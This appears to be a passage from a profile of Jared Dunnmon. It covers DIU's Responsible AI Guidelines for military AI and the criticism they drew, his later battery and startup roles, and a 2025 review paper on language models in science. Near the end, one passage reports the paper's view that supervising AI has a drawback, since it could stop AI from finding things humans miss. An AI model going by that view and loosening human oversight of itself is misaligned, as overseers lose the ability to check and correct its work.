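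The moderator of a Brookings (2022) panel introduced Dunnmon as the person who had led the work on the guidelines. Bryce Goodman of DIU, also a coauthor of the xView3 paper, coauthored them. The Software Engineering Institute (2022), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, says two of its staff helped develop them: Carol Smith, who studies how people interact with machines, and Alexandrea Van Deusen, a design researcher. In a text for Emerj's *The DIU’s Responsible AI Guidelines*, Dunnmon and Smith also credit feedback from government, industry and academia.

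In the planning phase, the company and its military customer define the task, the system's inputs and outputs, and the benchmark for its performance. They record where the data comes from and why it is relevant. They also identify who will use the system and do "harms modeling", which means working out who the system could hurt, how badly, and how likely that is.

According to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the company building the system explains during development how it will prevent anyone from manipulating the data. It also decides who is responsible for changes to the system's capabilities and plans how to monitor and audit the system. After deployment, it keeps checking that the data is still valid and the system still works, and documents any harm.

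The DIU report describes a medical project in which a team was building a system to examine X-rays. While working through the guidelines, the team realized that the system could cause patients with certain rare conditions to be denied critical care. As with hidden stratification, an average score would barely have shown the problem, so the team tested the model separately on the rare classes of images.

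The report's other case study was a project to help intelligence analysts identify foreign influence and criminal networks from public and commercial data. The vendor, Quantifind, describes the project in *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department’s “Ethical Principles for AI”*. Quantifind's software maps connections between people and organizations that analysts would struggle to find by hand. The team had to weigh the better performance of larger language models against the biases they could introduce. It also learned to measure the whole system as well as the individual models, which matters because errors compound. If three models work in sequence and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time.

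Quantifind praised the guidelines, but it was a DIU contractor and so not a neutral judge. It also said the guidelines matched many of its existing practices, so the project is weak evidence that they would change how a less careful company works.

### Dunnmon's case for the guidelines

In the Federal News Network interview, Dunnmon most emphasized the questions at the start of a project: what the task is, how the team will measure performance, and how the military does the job now. A team that can't answer these clearly can't tell whether the AI system is an improvement.

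The interviewer, Tom Temin, asked whether the training data mattered more for ethics than the algorithm. Dunnmon replied that the whole process mattered, because a team could start with suitable data and still train a bad model. A good model could also become a bad one if its surroundings changed and its assumptions no longer held. He therefore wanted teams to keep monitoring a model and reconsidering its possible harms as long as it was in use.

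This upkeep costs money. Dunnmon thought the expense could be worthwhile for a task such as searching a billion documents, which no group of people could read. But some people who had seen what it took to maintain an AI system told DIU they weren't sure it was worth it. Dunnmon said DIU's response was "that may be the right answer".

He also said that the guidelines were not DoD policy. FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance* noted that they applied only to DIU's purchases, a small fraction of what the military buys. Dunnmon told FedScoop that DIU could write them into a project's statement of work and contract milestones, which would give it some way to enforce them.

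### Criticism over autonomous weapons

The guidelines came out while the Pentagon was trying to repair relations with technology companies. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had protested the company's work on Project Maven, a military effort to analyze surveillance video, and Google did not renew the contract. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), DIU would require outside developers to use the guidelines for any military AI, from personnel software to target recognition.

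But MIT Technology Review pointed out in the same article that the guidelines contained nothing on autonomous weapons. VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) repeated the criticism and added that the guidelines were unlikely to satisfy people who saw any ethical guidance from the DoD as a paradox. Input's *Military assures us a lot of thought goes into building killer robots* was harsher, arguing that companies often design military AI to cause harm, so asking about the likelihood and magnitude of harm would do little to restrain them.

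Goodman replied, according to VentureBeat, that the guidelines couldn't reliably fix every case of biased data or a badly chosen algorithm, and that some proposed national security systems might have no route to responsible deployment. The DIU report makes the same point and adds that deciding not to build a system should be "an acceptable outcome" of following the guidelines.

This reply only partly answers the objection. The guidelines give a team a reason to stop, but they don't prohibit any kind of weapon, and they leave the decision to people who wanted the system. But the Pentagon already had a separate directive on autonomous weapons, so it was unlikely to set new limits in a short guide for one purchasing office.

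Critics also questioned how DIU had consulted outsiders. The report listed among the people consulted Meredith Whittaker, a leader of the Google protests who had moved to New York University's AI Now Institute. A spokesperson for the institute said that Whittaker had met the officials only once, to raise concerns about the direction of the work. The spokesperson said that calling this consultation could amount to "ethics-washing", where an organization cites its critics' brief involvement as a sign that they approve.

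### The first full year

DIU's unsigned *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes how the guidelines worked in practice. Eleven companies with active DIU prototypes tried them in 2022. Each of the three worksheets took roughly 2 to 6 hours, so a company that completed them all would spend about 6 to 18 hours. The total effort was greater, because each project also had a DIU program manager, a technical expert and support from a dedicated responsible AI team. Few other military offices are likely to have that kind of help.

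Some companies' first answers were too short for DIU to judge whether the project complied. Others thought the guidelines were a legal requirement and brought in their lawyers. One company was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. The matter was settled when DIU promised confidentiality and explained that it needed a description of the company's measurements, not its source code.

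DIU noticed that companies with a good grasp of responsible AI also tended to perform better overall, and suggested using this to choose between bidders. But the review gives no figures for the correlation, and with 11 companies it could easily be a coincidence.

DIU also explained that a successful review meant the participants had identified and documented a project's problems, not necessarily solved them. This supports the critics' view that the guidelines were better at starting discussions than at setting limits. The guidelines did have some influence outside DIU. The Department of Defense's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* lists the guidelines and worksheets among the materials behind a later department-wide toolkit.

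The biggest weakness was in monitoring after deployment, which Dunnmon had described as daily work. The DoD often lacked the staff or tools to check how a company's model was performing, and depended on the company to do it. Military customers rarely set aside money for monitoring, and most companies that reached the deployment phase were slow or reluctant to explain how they maintained their models. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defense establishment had yet audited an AI system in use.

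## Batteries, maritime logistics and public roles since 2023

Dunnmon left his post as technical director in 2023 and went into the battery industry. He later cofounded a maritime logistics startup. His official biographies from these years are short and differ on what he does now.

### Which biography is current

None of the biographies carries a date, so the table gives the date of a saved copy of each.

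| Post | Biography | Date of copy | Current or past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president of future technologies, Our Next Energy | Council on Foreign Relations | April 2024 | Current |
| The same | CISAC | February 2026 | Past |
| Senior adviser for strategic initiatives, DIU | Council on Foreign Relations | April 2024 | Current |
| The same | Defense Innovation Unit | June 2026 | Current |
| Term member, Council on Foreign Relations | Council on Foreign Relations | April 2024 | Current |
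| Cofounder and chief scientist, maritime logistics startup | CISAC | February 2026 | Current |

The startup is probably his main job now. CISAC describes the battery job as finished, while the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as current, so the CISAC text must be later. Neither company appears in his Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) biography, which suggests nobody has updated it for years. Snorkel AI repeats the DIU text almost word for word under a heading that calls him a former director of AI at DIU, so its page isn't independent evidence that he still works there.

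It is less clear whether he is still an adviser. CISAC's biography lists technical director as a past position but doesn't mention the adviser role, so it doesn't show that the role has ended. He has combined that role with a job in industry before and could be doing so again.

CISAC does not name the startup or describe its product, so it is unclear whether the company draws on the kind of ship detection Dunnmon worked on for xView3.

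### Why the military cares about batteries

Our Next Energy, a Michigan company, develops lithium iron phosphate batteries for vehicles and grid storage. Dunnmon's biographies give his title there but don't describe his projects. The job took him back to energy, his main subject before machine learning. Besides his combustion research, he had worked on models of nuclear fusion at Oxford's Mathematical Institute and on technology investment at the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, according to the Defense Innovation Unit.

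Drones, radios and much other portable military equipment run on lithium batteries, and Chinese companies dominate the supply. *Power Play*, an article from Marine Corps University, traces this to decades of American-led globalization that favored low costs over secure supply chains. Chinese manufacturers order materials and make components on such a large scale that their products are the cheapest. This gives the Pentagon's suppliers a strong commercial reason to depend on a country that the Pentagon treats as its main rival.

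China has already used this position as leverage, according to Fortune (2025). It has restricted exports of important battery materials, and some US drone companies have lost their supply of batteries. New factories in the United States and Europe only partly solve the problem, because they still rely on Chinese materials and technology. Congress responded in the 2024 defense authorization act by restricting the Pentagon's purchases of Chinese batteries. The restriction should help American manufacturers win military orders, but it does not lower their costs.

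### A paper on language models in science

Dunnmon also returned to academic publishing. He is eighth of 13 authors on *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a May 2025 paper about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. His affiliation on the paper is Stanford's Department of Biomedical Data Science, which does not appear in any of the biographies. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the paper that August under a new title, *Exploring the role of large language models in the scientific method*.

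The paper is a review that includes opinions and reports no new experiments. Hector Zenil of King's College London led the work, according to the college's *The age of AI Sci* (2025). The paper is evidence that Dunnmon was willing to put his name to its views, but it doesn't show which of them were his.

Its main claim is that AI had so far done little for fundamental science, which Zhang and colleagues define as the discovery of new principles or laws. King's College London gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's final shape very accurately but doesn't explain why the protein folds that way. Scientists who rely on such systems might end up with what the university calls "post-explanatory" science, where good predictions count for more than understanding.

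To do better, a model would have to generate good questions as well as answer them. Zhang and colleagues compare this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Each move in Go responds to one position and creates the next, so a program that plays against itself never runs out of new problems. Language models mostly learn to answer questions that others supply, and Zhang and colleagues call this difference an unsolved problem.

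### What the models could do

Zhang and colleagues treat research as a search. A scientist proposes a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to choose the next one. A language model can speed up the search by suggesting better hypotheses to test or by reducing the resources each test needs.

Observation is the easiest part to hand over to language models, which already label text as well as paid crowd workers or better. They can also describe a system whose workings nobody can see. Given examples of the system's inputs and outputs, a model proposes a rule, checks it against the examples and tries again. Researchers have used this approach on brain scans, and have had GPT-4 propose explanations for individual neurons in the older GPT-2, which has far too many to explain by hand.

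Laboratory experiments have supported some of the hypotheses. In one study, researchers asked a model for drug combinations that would attack a line of breast cancer cells without harming healthy ones, with a preference for approved drugs that were easy to obtain. Experiments supported some of its suggestions. In the Virtual Lab project, a team of AI agents (models that plan and use software tools) designed small antibody fragments to bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus, and laboratory tests confirmed the approach.

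Human judges have sometimes rated the models' ideas as less novel than people's. Zhang and colleagues reply that the ideas are still valuable because the models produce them quickly. This argument is convincing where a computer can test each idea in seconds, but less so in drug research, where many mediocre ideas would mostly lengthen the wait for laboratory tests.

For experiments, the paper describes a system that carried out two standard chemical reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. A language model planned the work. It looked up the reactions online, wrote code to calculate the quantities and called other tools to run the experiment. It received the result of each step and chose the next one. In an ordinary chat, a person does this by reading each reply and typing the next request.

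### How far to trust the results

Zhang and colleagues were much more doubtful about the models' reasoning. In one puzzle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister, but many models that did well on other tests often got it wrong. Models also did much worse on unfamiliar versions of simple tasks, such as addition in base 9. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models might be matching patterns more than reasoning.

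Asking a model to check its own work is unreliable because, without new information, it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The paper therefore favors external checks, such as experimental results or a formal proof checker.

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, is the clearest case. A model translates its argument into Lean, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows. To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind translated about a million problems into Lean, and the system learned from which of its attempted solutions passed. It reached the level of human competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But if the translation is wrong, Lean can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. Ordinary code gives a weaker check, because it can show that a proposed rule fails on an example but not that the rule always holds.

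Another remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 84% of the time. But one model's errors are rarely independent. If something in the question always misleads the model, all five answers will be wrong, and their agreement will look like confidence. Copied labeling functions cause the same problem in weak supervision.

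Zhang and colleagues propose that scientists measure the "algorithmic confidence" of AI systems on a continuous scale, much as statisticians report confidence in a result, instead of treating the systems as simply trustworthy or untrustworthy. The measure would account for the model, task, tools, workflow and any outside feedback, and it would predict reliability before the work began. They want all research done with language models to pass either this kind of test or a check by a person.

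The proposal is still a goal and has no formula for calculating the number. It could also have a form of hidden stratification, because an agent might score well on routine tasks but fail on the unfamiliar ones that matter most in research.

The paper also cites estimates that language models had helped write up to 17.5% of computer science papers and roughly 7% to 15% of peer reviews. Reviews written with their help tended to give higher scores than human reviewers gave the same papers, and the models often made similar criticisms of different papers. But models can read far more than any person, so Zhang and colleagues urge journals to publish more failed experiments for the models to learn from.

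### How the paper has aged

The doubts about reasoning were soon out of date. By late 2026, AI systems had proved several famous open problems in mathematics, and computers had checked many of the proofs. The failures on small puzzles came from much weaker models. But the paper was right that formal checking was a promising way to improve deductive reasoning.

Its larger question, whether AI can discover new laws of nature, is harder to answer from mathematics. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but testing a physical law requires observation. Experiments are slower and noisier than a proof checker, so progress in discovering physical laws may not be as fast.

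Zhang and colleagues also ask whether scientists will always want to supervise AI because they fear it is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from theirs. They see a drawback to supervision, since forcing AI to work as humans do could stop it from finding things that humans would miss. They do not discuss misaligned AI as a threat to human survival. Dunnmon does not appear to have spoken publicly since 2023 about catastrophic risks from AI or autonomous weapons.

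### AI at DIU after Dunnmon

Justin Norman, a former vice president for data science at Yelp, later held Dunnmon's old post. His Defense Innovation Unit biography also lists him as acting director of the AI and machine learning portfolio. His work included checking that AI systems perform as intended.

DIU has probably reorganized since then. In November 2026 its leadership page listed no portfolio under the old name. It did list an "AI Crosscutter" under Maria Danilova, alongside Autonomous Warfare, 10x and Kill Web (a military term for a network that connects sensors to weapons). The name "Crosscutter" suggests that the AI staff now support projects across the whole unit.

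The page emphasizes how quickly DIU buys: proposals run to five pages, prototype contracts can follow in 60 to 90 days, and a successful prototype can go into full production without further competition. On the same page, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth describes the unit's mission as turning commercial products into "tangible combat power".

It is unclear whether DIU still requires the Responsible AI Guidelines. They don't appear on the leadership page, but a page meant to attract companies might omit them even if they were still in force. Speed would be a weak reason to drop them, since companies needed only hours to fill in the worksheets. The direct route to production makes the planning questions more important, because without them a badly defined task could pass from a small prototype into a much larger purchase.
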